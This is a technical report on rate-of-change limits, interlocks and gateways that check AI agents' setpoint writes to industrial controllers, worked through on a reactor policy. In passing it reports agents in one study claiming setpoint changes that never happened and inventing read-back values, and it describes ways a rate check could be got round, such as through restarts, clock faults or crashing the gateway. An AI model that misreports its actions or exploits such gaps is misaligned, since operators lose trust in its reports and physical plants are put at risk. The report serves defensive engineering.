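# Rate-of-change limits and interlocks on machine-issued control commands

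## The path from a command to a physical change

Rate-of-change limits and interlocks are safeguards on the commands that software sends to industrial equipment. A rate-of-change limit caps how quickly a commanded value, such as a target temperature, can change. An interlock blocks a command or forces equipment into a predefined state while a certain condition holds, such as an active emergency shutdown. Both are old tools of control engineering, but they matter in a new way now that AI agents, which usually run on a language model and act through software tools, can write to the computers that run a plant.

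NIST, the US standards institute, calls such computers "operational technology". Its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) attributes many of their differences from office computing to their logic acting directly on the physical world. A wrong number in a controller's memory can start heating a tank at once, while one in a spreadsheet has no effect until somebody acts on it.

### From the agent to the heater

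Suppose the contents of a chemical reactor are at 50 °C and a piece of software issues a command to raise them to 55 °C. The software might be an optimiser, which periodically recalculates the cheapest operating point; a learned policy, which is a neural network trained to turn sensor readings into actions; or an agent. In each case, the downstream equipment receives much the same thing, the name of a tag (a named point in the control system) and a number to write there.

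An agent writes a new value by calling a tool, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that AI assistants use to discover and call software functions. The call may then pass through a gateway, which is software that sits between the agent and the control system and allows or refuses each write. If the gateway allows the write, an industrial protocol such as OPC UA carries the value to the programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that reads sensors and drives equipment in a repeated scan. In the PLC, the value becomes the new setpoint, which a control loop has to hold.

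On its next scan the loop finds a setpoint of 55 °C and a measured value of 50 °C, and computes from the gap how hard to drive the heater. In the simplest kind of loop the calculation is

u = u₀ + K(r − y)

where r is the setpoint, y the measured value, u the heater power, u₀ the power that holds the temperature steady and K a gain that an engineer has chosen. With a gain of 8 percentage points per degree (a made-up figure), the five-degree gap adds 40 points of heater power straight away. As the reactor warms, the gap closes and the power falls back. Most real loops also add a term for the error that has built up over time, but the path is the same.

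The agent wrote the setpoint and the loop wrote the actuator command (the heater power, or in another plant the opening of a valve), but neither wrote the measured value, which depends on the heater, the contents of the vessel and the conditions around it, and can change very slowly. In *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026), language-model agents changed setpoints on a working air-handling plant that conditions a test chamber. The chamber warmed by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C for each degree added to the supply-air setpoint, with a time constant of about three hours. A time constant is the time a simple lagging system takes to complete about 63% of its eventual change. If the chamber behaves this way, raising the setpoint by one degree warms it by roughly 0.05 °C in the first hour. The chamber also changed temperature for reasons unconnected with any agent. Two runs began with it warmer than its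 equilibrium because of other users' daytime experiments.

A limit on the setpoint therefore restricts what software can request. It limits the actual temperature only indirectly, through the control loop and the physics. If a tool also exposes the actuator command, an agent can set the heater power directly, and then no loop reduces the power as the vessel approaches its target temperature.

### Where a check can stand

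The closest place to the agent for a check is the agent's own tool. A check there can read the call's arguments and anything else the programmer lets the tool look up, and it can run in milliseconds unless it waits for a person. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) describes a PLC programming assistant with four levels of access: advice in text, display of code, compilation at the engineer's request, and deployment to the PLC only after the engineer explicitly confirms it. This is an example of a check in the tool, although it protects the controller's program rather than the setpoints that this subject mostly concerns. Like any check in a tool, it covers only the writes that go through that tool.

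An ordinary tool interface may protect very little. In *IndustriConnect*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) built a set of MCP adapters that let an AI assistant use industrial protocols, and tested the ones for Modbus, MQTT and OPC UA. The write protection consists of switches that turn writing on or off, address validation and, for Modbus, a check that the value is between 0 and 65,535. The Modbus adapter rejected a write of 70,000 in all 30 trials. But 65,535 is only the largest number that fits in a 16-bit register, so if a register held a temperature in tenths of a degree, the check would allow 6,553.5 °C. The simulated Modbus device in the tests had registers for valve position and heater power, so an assistant with writing switched on could also have set actuator commands.

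Xavier and colleagues acknowledge that their adapters have no per-user authorisation and no audit log, and they warn that prompt injection (text planted to steer a language model) could trigger unintended writes. They recommend human approval for safety-critical writes. All 870 runs of their benchmark went to simulated endpoints on the same machine, with median times mostly between 1 and 8 milliseconds, and used fixed test scripts without a language model. The results are evidence that the adapters report errors in an orderly way, but they don't show whether a plant controlled through them would be safe.

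A gateway can use more information to check a write because it sees the writes of every agent that connects through it, can remember the writes it has accepted, and can read other tags before deciding. The open-source gateway otgate sits between an agent and an OPC UA server. According to Glama's *otgate* page, a directory's copy of the project's documentation, the gateway added an average of 0.16 milliseconds per call to a read from a simulated reactor, and writes need one further read for the checks. This delay is negligible for an agent that changes a setpoint every few seconds. A more serious limitation is that this kind of gateway acts only when a call arrives, so it does nothing if the reactor starts to overheat between two writes. It also cannot stop an agent that reaches the server by another route, so the documentation tells users to block all other connections to the server with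 a firewall.

The PLC reads its inputs on every scan, typically every few milliseconds to some tens of milliseconds, so it can act without waiting for a command. It can limit or override a value no matter who sent it, including a human operator at a screen. But it usually lacks context. It has a number in its memory and may have no record of which agent requested that value or why.

The safety instrumented system is separate from ordinary control and has its own sensors, logic and final devices. A later section examines this independence. The system normally monitors the process rather than the commands, and when it detects a hazardous condition, such as excessive pressure, it closes valves or cuts the heating. The logic can respond in a fraction of a second, though a large valve may need several seconds to close. The last layer is hardware that needs no software, such as a relief valve that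 opens against a spring or a thermal cut-out that breaks the heater's circuit. Such a device responds to a single physical quantity, as fast as its mechanism allows.

Safeguards earlier on the path can act sooner, but they depend more on data from other equipment. A gateway can reject a setpoint of 200 °C before the reactor has warmed by a tenth of a degree, but it relies on tags and timestamps sent over a network. The relief valve relies only on the pressure against its disc, so it can't act until that pressure has built up.

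### The reactor policy

The rest of this report uses the reactor policy in otgate's documentation as its worked example. The project is small and early (version 0.1), and its tests run against simulators, but it is a good example because its developers wrote down both the rules and the known gaps. The documentation is slightly inconsistent in places. For instance, the list of limitations still rules out separate policies for separate callers, although the same document explains how to give each agent its own.

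An agent may read the measured temperature but not write it. It may write the temperature setpoint under four limits:

- The value must lie between 40 and 80 °C.
- It may change by at most 5 °C per 60 seconds. This is the rate check, which compares a requested value with the last accepted write and with the time since then.
- It may drift by at most 10 °C in either direction from where it stood an hour ago. This is the cumulative limit, and it exists because an agent could otherwise make a large change out of many small steps, each slow enough to pass the rate check.
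- No write may pass while the emergency shutdown is active. This is the interlock.

Every write to the setpoint also needs a person's approval, and the gateway refuses any tag that the policy does not list.

In computing, "rate limit" can also mean a cap on the number of messages per second. The OPC Foundation's *Implementation and deployment considerations* is discussing message flow when it says that OPC UA provides no rate control and leaves it to each implementation. A client could stay within the strictest message cap and still move the setpoint from 40 to 80 °C, since that takes one message.

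According to its documentation, otgate first checks whether the policy lists the tag, then whether the access level permits writing, followed by the value range, the interlocks, the rate of change and finally approval. It rejects a write at the first check that fails. Because a write must pass every check, the order does not change which writes get through, but it does determine the reason that the agent and the audit log receive. For example, a request for 200 °C during an emergency shutdown would be rejected as out of range, with no mention of the shutdown. Putting approval last also spares the operator requests that an earlier check would refuse. The documented order omits the cumulative limit, so it is unclear which reason a write would get if it broke both that limit and the rate limit.

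A short demonstration script sends five requests to a simulated reactor.

| Request | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the measured temperature | Allowed | The reading is 55.0 °C |
| Write a setpoint of 60 °C | Held | A person must approve it |
| Write a setpoint of 200 °C | Refused | Outside 40 to 80 °C |
| Write 60 °C during an emergency shutdown | Refused | Interlock active |
| Write 78 °C one second later | Refused | 28 °C in 1 s, against a limit of 5 °C per 60 s |

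None of the four writes reached the simulated reactor. The request for 78 °C was refused only because the change was too fast; 78 °C is itself an acceptable setpoint. The refusal gives the change as 28 °C because the rate check measures from the existing setpoint of 50 °C, not from the reactor temperature of 55 °C that the script had just read.

The request in the second row got past the rate check to the approval stage, even though its setpoint of 60 °C is 10 °C above the 50 °C in the later refusal, twice what the policy allows in a minute. The gateway probably had no earlier write in memory at that point. According to the documentation, the default settings exempt the first write to a tag after a restart from the rate check.

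Joo and Kim apply a similar set of checks to commands sent to a real plant. Their safety layer checks whether the run allows the tag, whether the value is in range, and whether a person has written to the plant recently. The otgate policy lacks this last check. The layer then applies limits on step size, hourly change, cumulative change, and the waiting time between changes. If the command passes, the layer writes the value and reads it back from the equipment to confirm that it took effect. It records all commands, including those it refuses.

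### Why the checks ignore the agent's reasons

None of these tests takes into account why the agent requested 78 °C, so a rule against fast changes will also refuse a fast change that happens to be right. This is sometimes a defect, but the way language models behave is a reason to accept it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, points out that developers usually build randomness into these models, so the same input can produce different outputs, and that the models often work too opaquely for anyone to audit their reasons. They can also invent data. CISA concludes that they "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in a plant, and advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. A comparison of two numbers has none of these problems.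 Given the same request, remembered write, clock reading and interlock state, it gives the same result every time, and an engineer can work out that result on paper beforehand.

Joo and Kim's live runs suggest that such a check often has to refuse commands even when nobody is attacking the plant. The agents knew their goal but had to discover from refusals which setpoint they were allowed to change. The safety layer refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it in 14 runs. Fifteen of the refused commands named a setpoint outside the run's permission, nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one exceeded the permitted step. Eleven of the fifteen were reasonable attempts to change the chilled-water setpoint, which should be adjusted together with the permitted one according to the plant's operating knowledge.

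The agents' accounts of their actions were less reliable than the commands. In at least four of the 14 runs, they reported setpoint changes that never happened. In one temperature run, an agent reported five changes during 3 hours and 10 minutes in which it issued no command, and it gave read-back values for four of them. It twice observed that the setpoint had not moved, and both times it attributed this to the plant.

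## How a rate check judges a write

A rate check makes no use of an agent's account of what it has changed. For each tag it stores two numbers, the last accepted value and the time of acceptance, and it judges the next request against this pair. Suppose the gateway accepted a reactor setpoint of 50 °C at 12:00:00 and an agent requests 52 °C thirty seconds later. The check then works as follows:

1. Read the stored pair and the clock.
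2. Work out the size of the change (2 °C) and the elapsed time (30 s).
3. Compare the two with the limit, and refuse the write if the change is too large for the time.
4. If the write also passes every other check, send it to the server and replace the stored pair with 52 °C and 12:00:30.

A rate check usually ignores the direction of a change. otgate's refusal message, for example, gives the change as an absolute value, |78.0 − 50.0|. The same limit therefore applies to heating and cooling, although an operator whose reactor is running hot may want to lower the setpoint much faster than anyone should raise it. A developer can allow for this by setting a separate limit for each direction.

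The stored pair should belong to the tag, not the agent. According to Glama, otgate keeps one history for all the agents that connect through it. If two agents had separate histories and both had last written 50 °C, one could write 55 °C and the other 45 °C a second later. Each write would differ by only 5 °C from that agent's last value, but the second would lower the setpoint by 10 °C at once.

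### Why a refused request must not change the record

The check should store a requested value only if it accepts the write. If it also stored refused values, an agent at 50 °C could request 78 °C, be refused, and repeat the request a second later. The stored value would by then be 78 °C, so the check would calculate a change of zero and let the write pass. Agents do keep asking after a refusal. One of Joo and Kim's temperature runs ended after five refusals in a row because the agent kept requesting changes after it had reached the cumulative limit.

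Storing only the time of a refused request would cause the opposite fault. At a limit of 5 °C per 60 seconds, a 2 °C change is allowed only once 24 seconds have passed since the stored time. An agent that retried every 10 seconds would reset that time with each request and never be allowed the change, and one faulty agent could keep all the others from changing the setpoint.

The same rule covers a request that passes the rate check but fails a later one, or is still waiting for a person's approval, since its value has not reached the reactor either. According to otgate's documentation, the gateway measures from the last write it let through. The demonstration is consistent with this, because in the last refusal the gateway measured 78 °C from 50 °C, although the script had already asked for 60 °C twice and 200 °C once. The stored value can still be wrong for other reasons, such as a restart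 or somebody else's change, which the next section covers.

### Three ways to compare a change with the time

Developers can implement the limit "at most 5 °C per 60 s" as at least three different tests. Let v₀ and t₀ be the stored value and time, and let v and t be the value and time of the new request. The change is Δ = |v − v₀| and the elapsed time is τ = t − t₀.

A **quotient check** divides the change by the elapsed time and accepts the write if

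Δ / τ ≤ 5/60

Programming this as Δ ≤ (5/60)τ is safer because it gives the same answer without dividing by zero when two requests have the same timestamp. The permitted change starts at zero and grows by one degree every 12 seconds.

A **step-and-wait check** has a maximum step S and a minimum wait W, and accepts the write if

Δ ≤ S and τ ≥ W

With S = 5 °C and W = 60 s, the setpoint can move by up to 5 °C once a minute. Joo and Kim's safety layer includes a check of this kind, but it never had to reject a command for coming too soon, perhaps because the test program prompted the agents only every ten minutes.

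A step limit needs a minimum wait between writes to limit the rate of change. OSPREY's *Architecture Overview* describes a framework through which AI agents operate equipment such as particle accelerators. The framework checks each write against a minimum, a maximum and a step size, then passes it to an approval stage, but the overview lists no minimum wait. If the reactor had only those numerical limits, an agent could raise the setpoint from 40 to 80 °C in eight steps of 5 °C within a few seconds. A person who approves every write would presumably notice. But OSPREY's approval stage can also be set to let the model decide when to ask for approval, or to skip approval, and then the step size alone does very little to limit how fast the setpoint changes.

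An **allowance check** treats permitted change as a stock that refills with time up to a cap. It stores a third number, a₀, which is what remained of the allowance after the last accepted write. When a request arrives, the allowance has grown to

a = min(C, a₀ + (5/60)τ)

where C is the cap. The check accepts the write if Δ ≤ a, and then stores a − Δ as the new remainder. Programmers know this as a token bucket and normally use it to count messages. The Python library PyrateLimiter includes a mirror image of it, which stores the amount owed and lets that drain away with time. For a setpoint, the unit is a degree instead of a message.

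The table shows how all three handle the same requests. At time zero, software has just written the existing setpoint of 50 °C again, so the allowance is full at its cap of 5 °C.

| Time | Request | Quotient check | Step-and-wait check | Allowance check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 78 °C | Refused: 28 °C, limit 0.08 °C | Refused: step too large, wait too short | Refused: 28 °C, allowance 5 °C |
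| 30 s | 52 °C | Accepted: 2 °C, limit 2.5 °C | Refused: wait too short | Accepted: 3 °C left |
| 40 s | 54 °C | Refused: 2 °C, limit 0.83 °C | Refused: wait too short | Accepted: 1.83 °C left |
| 60 s | 55 °C | Refused: 3 °C, limit 2.5 °C | Accepted: 5 °C after 60 s | Accepted: 2.5 °C left |
| 540 s | 80 °C | Accepted: 28 °C, limit 42.5 °C | Refused: 25 °C step | Refused: 25 °C, allowance 5 °C |

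All three checks reject the jump to 78 °C after one second, so a test needs later requests, where their results differ, to distinguish them. The step-and-wait check is awkward for an agent that makes small corrections, because a change of 2 °C has to wait as long as one of 5 °C. The quotient check accepts the correction at 30 seconds, but then discards any permitted change the write did not use and starts again from zero. The allowance check keeps the remainder, so it is the only one that accepts 54 °C ten seconds later.

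The checks also differ in how they handle a repeated value. Some software rewrites its current setpoint every few seconds to show that it is still running. The quotient check accepts each repeat as a write of zero change and updates the stored time, so a program that repeats every ten seconds can never move by more than 0.83 °C at a time. Under the step-and-wait check, a repeat may use up the one write allowed per minute. The allowance check is unaffected, since a change of zero uses none of the allowance. The other two can avoid the problem by updating the stored time only when the value changes.

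### What a quiet period permits

The last row of the table shows a serious weakness in the quotient check. The permitted change grows until the next write. After 5 minutes and 36 seconds it reaches 28 °C, so the jump from 50 to 78 °C would pass. After eight minutes it reaches 40 °C, the full width of the permitted range, and a single write can take the setpoint from 40 to 80 °C. The check allows this because the change averages 5 °C per minute over the eight minutes since the last write, even though the setpoint did not move during that time.

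The control loop receives the new setpoint all at once. With the illustrative gain of 8 percentage points of heater power per degree, a 40 °C step corresponds to 320 points, so the heater would go to full power and stay there until the gap between temperature and setpoint narrowed to 12.5 °C or less. The quiet period does not reduce this response.

Idle time matters particularly for agents, which may write a setpoint and then do nothing for a long while. If a program sends a new value every second, the change the quotient check allows never grows large, so the check is a reasonable limit on the slope. But an agent that looks at the reactor every ten minutes could move the setpoint across its whole range each time.

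In the reactor policy, the cumulative limit is a second defence and would stop the setpoint from jumping 40 °C after an hour without changes. A quotient check could still allow a jump of 10 °C after two minutes without changes, which is twice the figure in the rule.

A cap on the step removes the idle-time effect. The quotient check becomes

Δ ≤ min(S, (5/60)τ)

and with S = 5 °C, no quiet period, however long, permits more than 5 °C in one write. The step-and-wait check has this cap already, and in the allowance check C plays the same part. With these figures, all three then need at least seven minutes to move the setpoint from 40 to 80 °C, counted from the first change, because one 5 °C step can pass immediately and the seven others need a minute each. An uncapped quotient check permits the same move in one scan of the PLC.

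Even with the cap, the allowance check and the capped quotient check can each let the setpoint move by 10 °C in 60 seconds. After a quiet period, the agent can use the full 5 °C at once, and either check then releases another 5 °C over the next 60 seconds. In general, the allowance check permits a change of up to C + (5/60)L in a period of L seconds. To limit movement to 5 °C in any minute, an engineer must make the cap and one minute's refill add up to 5 °C, for example with a cap of 2 °C and a refill of 3 °C per minute. This slows sustained movement and reduces the largest single step.

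The alternative is to keep a list of all writes accepted in the last 60 seconds and add up their changes. This enforces the stated limit exactly but uses more memory. For a limit of 1,000 calls per minute, the list takes roughly 89 kilobytes, compared with about 100 bytes without it, according to PyrateLimiter. That difference can matter for a busy web service, but a reactor setpoint changes a few times an hour, so the list would hold only a handful of entries.

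### Which design otgate uses

otgate's documentation does not settle which of these tests the gateway applies. All three designs would refuse the demonstration's jump to 78 °C, and a developer could print the same refusal message for each. The documentation also gives an example of a setpoint that rises in steps of 2.5 °C until the cumulative limit stops it, but the example has no times. A quotient check would need 30 seconds between those steps and a step-and-wait check 60.

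The phrase "5 per 60s" in that message could also describe a fourth design, in which the 5 °C limit applies only if the last accepted write is less than 60 seconds old. After a minute, any step would pass the rate check. This would be worse than the uncapped quotient check, which allows a full-range step only after eight minutes.

Anyone who runs the gateway could use a few requests to find out how it applies the limit. The setpoint should first have stood at 50 °C for an hour, so that the cumulative limit doesn't interfere. Before each request, the tester should get a fresh write of 50 °C accepted to restart the clock. If a request for 60 °C passes the rate check after 61 seconds, the limit applies only within the minute. If it fails at 61 seconds but passes at 130, the gateway uses an uncapped quotient. If it fails both times, there is a cap, and a request for 52 °C after 30 seconds will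 show whether there is also a fixed wait. An operator who writes "5 per 60 s" into a policy should know which rule applies, because the largest single step could be 5 °C or the whole range.

### Limits on the number of calls

Many tools for AI agents offer a "rate limit" only in the computing sense of a cap on calls. The time-based limiter in Microsoft's *oai.rate_limiters*, part of a framework for building agents, checks only the time since the last operation. If too little time has passed, it pauses the program until the next operation is due. A delay works better for a web request than for a setpoint, because the agent chose the setpoint from a temperature reading that gets older during the pause.

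PolicyLayer's *WinCC Unified MCP XT* offers a similar rule for a tool that lets an agent write tags through Siemens's operator-interface software. It suggests a limit of ten calls per hour to prevent bulk modifications. As with any cap on messages, each call could still cross the reactor's whole range. The tool's name, "write-tag-values", also suggests that one call can change several tags, in which case ten calls could make many more than ten changes.

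A limit on change also does little to prevent large numbers of calls. Under the quotient check, a change of 0.001 °C needs only 0.012 seconds, so an agent could send 5,000 such writes in a minute and stay within 5 °C per 60 s. These writes would hardly affect the reactor, but they might strain the network, the server and the audit log. Refused requests also take up the gateway's time, and a limit on accepted changes does not reduce their number.

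A step-and-wait check comes closest to doing both jobs, since its wait limits the number of accepted writes. But a separate step limit and call limit do not always give a useful rate limit. Steps of 5 °C and 60 calls per hour average 5 °C per minute, but if the counter allows those calls at any time within the hour, an agent can make the first eight within a second and cross the whole range.

Plants therefore need both kinds of limit. otgate has a separate setting for each, although the reactor policy uses only the limit on change. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) also lists velocity and acceleration limits separately from command-rate limits. It recommends enforcing all of them in firmware or the control layer where possible, and otherwise in deterministic tool code.

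### On/off commands

Every change to a pump that is either running or stopped is the same size. If off is 0 and on is 1, a maximum step below 1 blocks all switching and a maximum step of 1 blocks none. The check can therefore limit only the time between switches. A quotient limit of 1 per 600 s requires at least ten minutes between them.

This can protect equipment that suffers from frequent starts, such as a large electric motor. It does not block the first command, so if an agent opens a drain valve at the wrong moment, the check lets the command through and the tank empties. The check also cannot make the valve open more gently. That has to be done by the valve's own drive or by logic in the PLC.

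The limit can do harm if it applies in both directions. An agent that starts a pump by mistake and notices at once would have to wait ten minutes before the check accepted its command to stop. If one state is clearly safer, the rule should limit only switching into the other. otgate accepts on/off values as well as numbers, but its documentation doesn't explain how the rate setting treats them.

Rate checks are a worse fit for numbers that stand for modes. If 1 means manual, 2 automatic and 5 cleaning, the difference between two of these numbers has no physical meaning, so the step from 1 to 2 is not a smaller change than the step from 1 to 5.

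For such commands it makes more sense to ask who authorised the change and whether conditions permit it. Morrison (2026), in *Consented and Attributable Agent Authority for Operational-Technology Control Actions*, proposes sorting agents' commands by their possible physical consequences. A setpoint move within a bounded range falls into the middle class, for which Morrison recommends that a person decide on the particular command. Operating a breaker or changing a mode with safety or reliability consequences falls into the highest class, and the control system must refuse the command unless it carries a record that a named person decided on it. The proposal is one person's Internet-Draft, which is a working document and not a standard, and it leaves each plant to assign its own commands to the classes.

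## Errors in the remembered value and the clock

A rate check compares a request with the gateway's record, not with the setpoint in the PLC. Suppose the gateway accepted 50 °C at 12:00:00. At 12:00:40 an operator raises the setpoint to 75 °C from a panel that doesn't go through the gateway. At 12:01:00 the agent requests 54 °C. The check calculates a rise of 4 °C in 60 seconds, which is within the limit of 5 °C, and allows the write. The setpoint in the PLC drops by 21 °C in a single step.

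The same error can block harmless requests. If the agent had read the live setpoint and asked for 74 °C, the check would have calculated a rise of 24 °C and refused. With a 5 °C cap on the step, the check accepts only requests between 45 and 55 °C, which would lower the real setpoint by 20 to 30 °C. Waiting doesn't help, because a refused request leaves the record unchanged. The check keeps refusing small changes and allowing large ones until someone corrects the record or moves the setpoint back towards 50 °C.

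If s is the live setpoint, v₀ the stored value and v the requested value, then

|v − s| ≤ |v − v₀| + |v₀ − s|

The rate check limits only the first term on the right. The second term is the error in the record, here 25 °C, which a stricter limit does not reduce.

otgate's developers list this among the gateway's known limitations. According to Glama, the rate check does not use the trend in the historian, which is the database where a plant records its tag values over time.

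### How the record goes wrong

An operator's panel is the most common cause of a wrong stored value, and a plant can't just remove it, because people need a way to control the reactor when the gateway fails. Other software may also write to the same controller by a different protocol. In *A Setpoint Write Is Not Actuation*, a single-author Internet-Draft, Das (2026) calls such routes alternate paths and says that a plant must close them or list them as exceptions. The list would also be useful for a rate check, since any route on it can make the stored value wrong.

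The controller can also change its own setpoint without the change passing through the gateway. A PLC may move to the next step of a recipe, or shutdown logic may reset the setpoint to a low value. Many controllers make the setpoint follow the measured value while an operator runs the heater by hand, so that the heater power doesn't jump when automatic control resumes.

An accepted write may also fail to reach the equipment. If the gateway records 55 °C but the PLC stays at 50 °C, the gateway treats a request for 60 °C a minute later as a 5 °C change, while the value in the PLC changes by 10 °C. A later section covers the lost connections and silent failures that cause this.

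Two gateways with separate records can cause large swings even if nobody else writes to the reactor. Suppose the setpoint has stood at 60 °C for an hour. One agent raises it to 65 and then 70 °C through the first gateway, and a second agent lowers it to 55 and then 50 °C through the other. Each agent stays within 5 °C per minute and 10 °C per hour according to its own gateway's record. If the agents then keep resending their last values, each gateway calculates a change of zero every time, but the setpoint jumps by 20 °C with every write.

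A shared record prevents this. PyrateLimiter can keep its state in a database that several programs use, and it reads and updates that state in one indivisible step, so two programs cannot both act on the same old number. A developer who adapted the design for setpoints would have to hold the lock on the record until the write to the PLC was complete. Otherwise, two writes could arrive in the opposite order to the one in the record. The developer would also have to remove the library's deletion of idle entries. Deletion is harmless when the library counts messages, because an idle client has no recent messages to count, but for a setpoint it would erase the value that the next request needs.

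### Restarts

otgate keeps its rate history in memory by default, which is why the first write after a restart escapes the rate check. The reactor policy's range, interlock and approval checks still apply to that write, but the rate check would not prevent a step across the whole range.

Restarts are a normal part of running the gateway. Its documentation recommends a supervisor program that restarts it after a crash, and adding an agent or revoking an agent's access also requires a restart. If an agent found a request that crashed the gateway, it could get an unchecked write after each crash.

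The documentation's feature summary describes the rate limit as "durable across restarts", but this is true only if the user has set a file path for the history. Even then, the stored value may be out of date after a restart. If the gateway is down for eight minutes, operators may well adjust the reactor by hand in that time, and an uncapped quotient check would then allow a change of 40 °C from the outdated value.

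### Clock faults

At a limit of 5 °C per 60 seconds, every 12 seconds of error in the elapsed time changes the permitted step by 1 °C. The table shows what a check would permit 10 seconds after an accepted write.

| Fault | Elapsed time as calculated | Uncapped quotient check permits | With a 5 °C cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 s | 0.83 °C | 0.83 °C |
| Clock set forward 5 minutes | 310 s | 25.8 °C | 5 °C |
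| Clock set forward 1 hour | 3,610 s | 300.8 °C | 5 °C |
| Request time from a machine 1 minute ahead | 70 s | 5.83 °C | 5 °C |
| Clock set back 1 hour | −3,590 s | Nothing | Nothing |

A clock can jump forward without an attack. A technician or an automatic time service may correct a slow clock, or the start of daylight saving time may add an hour in a program that uses local time. The cap is again the best protection, because it limits the damage to one early step per jump.

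A backward clock jump normally makes the check too strict. If the clock goes back an hour, the agent cannot change anything, even to make a useful correction, until the clock passes the stored time again. But if the program divides the change by the elapsed time, the check can allow a write it should refuse. A change from 50 to 78 °C gives 28 / (−3,590), which is negative and therefore below the limit, so the write passes. The program should treat a negative elapsed time as a fault and refuse the write.

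If the host computer suspends the gateway's virtual machine for ten minutes, perhaps to take a backup, the machine's clock may be ten minutes slow when it resumes and then jump forward as it synchronises. The elapsed time measured after the jump is correct, but the gateway has observed nothing for those ten minutes, and an uncapped quotient check would allow a change of 50 °C.

Timestamps from different machines cause errors even when neither clock jumps. If the stored time comes from the OPC UA server and the request time from the agent's computer, the check counts any difference between their clocks as elapsed time. If both readings come from the gateway, a constant error in its clock cancels out. The check should never use a time that the agent supplies, because the agent could then choose how large a change to allow itself.

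PyrateLimiter's documentation warns that clocks matter more for its compact design, which measures elapsed time instead of keeping a list of calls. The otgate documentation describes the gateway's rate limit as "wall-clock", which suggests that it subtracts one ordinary system time from another and is open to clock faults.

The usual remedy is a monotonic clock, a counter that only runs forwards and is unaffected by changes to the date and time. It typically starts when the computer does. If the gateway takes both readings from this counter, resetting the system clock has no effect on the limit. Some systems stop the counter while the computer is suspended, so the check then allows too little change.

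A monotonic clock doesn't solve the problem of restarts, because its counter resets when the computer reboots. If the durable history holds a reading of 1,000,000 seconds and the new counter is at 30, the difference is negative, and a check that refused negative times would block the agent for more than 11 days. Readings from two computers can't be compared either, because each counter has its own starting point. Discarding the old reading at startup and counting elapsed time from the restart is simpler, and makes the agent wait a minute at most.

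### Comparing with the live setpoint

The most useful remedy for a wrong stored value is to read the setpoint from the PLC just before the comparison. In the opening example, the check would read 75 °C, calculate a change of 21 °C and refuse the write. This handles errors caused by other writers, other gateways, failed writes and restarts. It requires one extra read. otgate already makes one before each write, but which tag it reads is undocumented.

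If the gateway reads only the live value, its stored time remains out of date. In the same example, a request for 70 °C at 12:01:00 would differ from the live setpoint by 5 °C and come 60 seconds after the gateway's last accepted write. It would pass, even though the operator had moved the setpoint by 25 °C only 20 seconds earlier. When the live value differs from the stored one, the gateway should store the live value with the current time and check the request against that pair.

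The comparison between the remembered value and the value read back needs a small tolerance. In the otgate developers' tests with a simulator, values came back exactly as the gateway had written them. But a controller that stores tenths of a degree would return 54.3 °C after a write of 54.27 °C, and with an exact comparison the gateway would treat the difference as somebody else's change.

A live reading may also be out of date. In January 2019, a measurement of the power flow on four lines between the German and Austrian grids froze, and a controller that balances the German grid went on using it. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, says in its *Report on Deterministic Frequency Deviations* (2019) that the fault contributed to a long-lasting frequency deviation, averaging 30 millihertz below the normal 50 Hz. According to an earlier ENTSO-E technical report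 (2019), the disturbance began on 9 January, and the German operator TenneT found and corrected the error only on the morning of 11 January. A frozen value can look plausible, so a gateway should also check that the source is still updating, for example with a counter that the PLC increases on every scan.

Even with a correct reading, a rate check does not prevent the agent from reversing the operator's decision. The agent could bring the setpoint back from 75 to 54 °C in little more than four minutes, in steps of 5 °C or less, unless another limit stopped it. A pause after any human write, like the one on Joo and Kim's air-handling plant, keeps the operator's change in place for a time.

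A gateway could also check how fast the reactor's measured temperature is changing. This can reveal heating that no setpoint write explains, such as heat from the reaction itself, but it is a poor substitute for comparing setpoints. If sensor noise moves each reading by up to 0.2 °C either way, two readings one second apart can differ by 0.4 °C at a constant temperature, an apparent rate of 24 °C per minute. Comparing readings a minute apart reduces the false rate to 0.4 °C per minute, but the check then takes a minute to detect a real change.

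Lag is the more serious problem. If the response were proportional, a 40 °C setpoint jump in a chamber as slow as Joo and Kim's would warm the air by only about 2 °C in the first hour, far below a limit of 5 °C per minute. The measured trend would look normal even though the setpoint had crossed its entire range.

### Many devices moving together

Even with a perfect record and clock, a rate check on one setpoint does not account for other equipment. Suppose a site has twenty such reactors, each with a 50 kW electric heater and the illustrative gain of 8 percentage points per degree. A permitted step of 5 °C adds 20 kW to one heater. If twenty agents all make that step on the hour, the site's demand rises by 400 kW at once, even though every write is within its limit. This could easily happen if the agents run on the same schedule or respond to the same electricity price.

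The European grid shows the effect on a much larger scale. Demand for electricity changes fairly smoothly, but the market long traded power mainly in hourly blocks, so many generators changed their output together at the start of each hour. In a 2019 report, ENTSO-E attributes about 85% of the frequency deviations above 75 mHz in the previous two years to these hourly changes. On the evening of 10 January 2019, the hourly change coincided with the frozen measurement, and the frequency fell to 49.808 Hz. The drop triggered an automatic cut in supply to French industrial customers whose contracts allowed such interruptions, which removed 1,250 MW of demand within five seconds.

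The report shows that generators following their own schedules can disturb the system they share, but not that every generator was obeying a ramp limit. Its preferred remedy was trading in 15-minute blocks, with ramp requirements on generators as a further measure.

Europe's main day-ahead market made that change on 1 October 2025. Böttcher, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Market Reforms on Deterministic Frequency Deviations*, compared the following three months with the same months of 2024. The time the grid frequency spent at least 75 mHz above normal fell from 2.23 to 0.61 hours, and the time it spent at least 75 mHz below normal fell from 3.49 to 1.70 hours. Other differences between the two years may explain part of this, but the hourly pattern weakened while the quarter-hourly one grew, as expected if the trading blocks were responsible. A dip at 22:00 remained. Böttcher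 and colleagues suggest that wind turbines slow down or stop then to meet night-time noise rules, which would be another case of a shared rule moving many machines at once.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is a less exact example, because it is evidence of harm from missing limits rather than from plants that each kept to one. ENTSO-E (2026) attributes it to many interacting factors, including oscillations, poor voltage control and rapid reductions in output. Some renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the power they delivered. Absorbing reactive power holds the voltage down, so when such a plant cut its output quickly, the voltage rose quickly. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a media briefing on the findings, adds that generators without ramp limits sometimes changed output at a rate comparable with a switching event.

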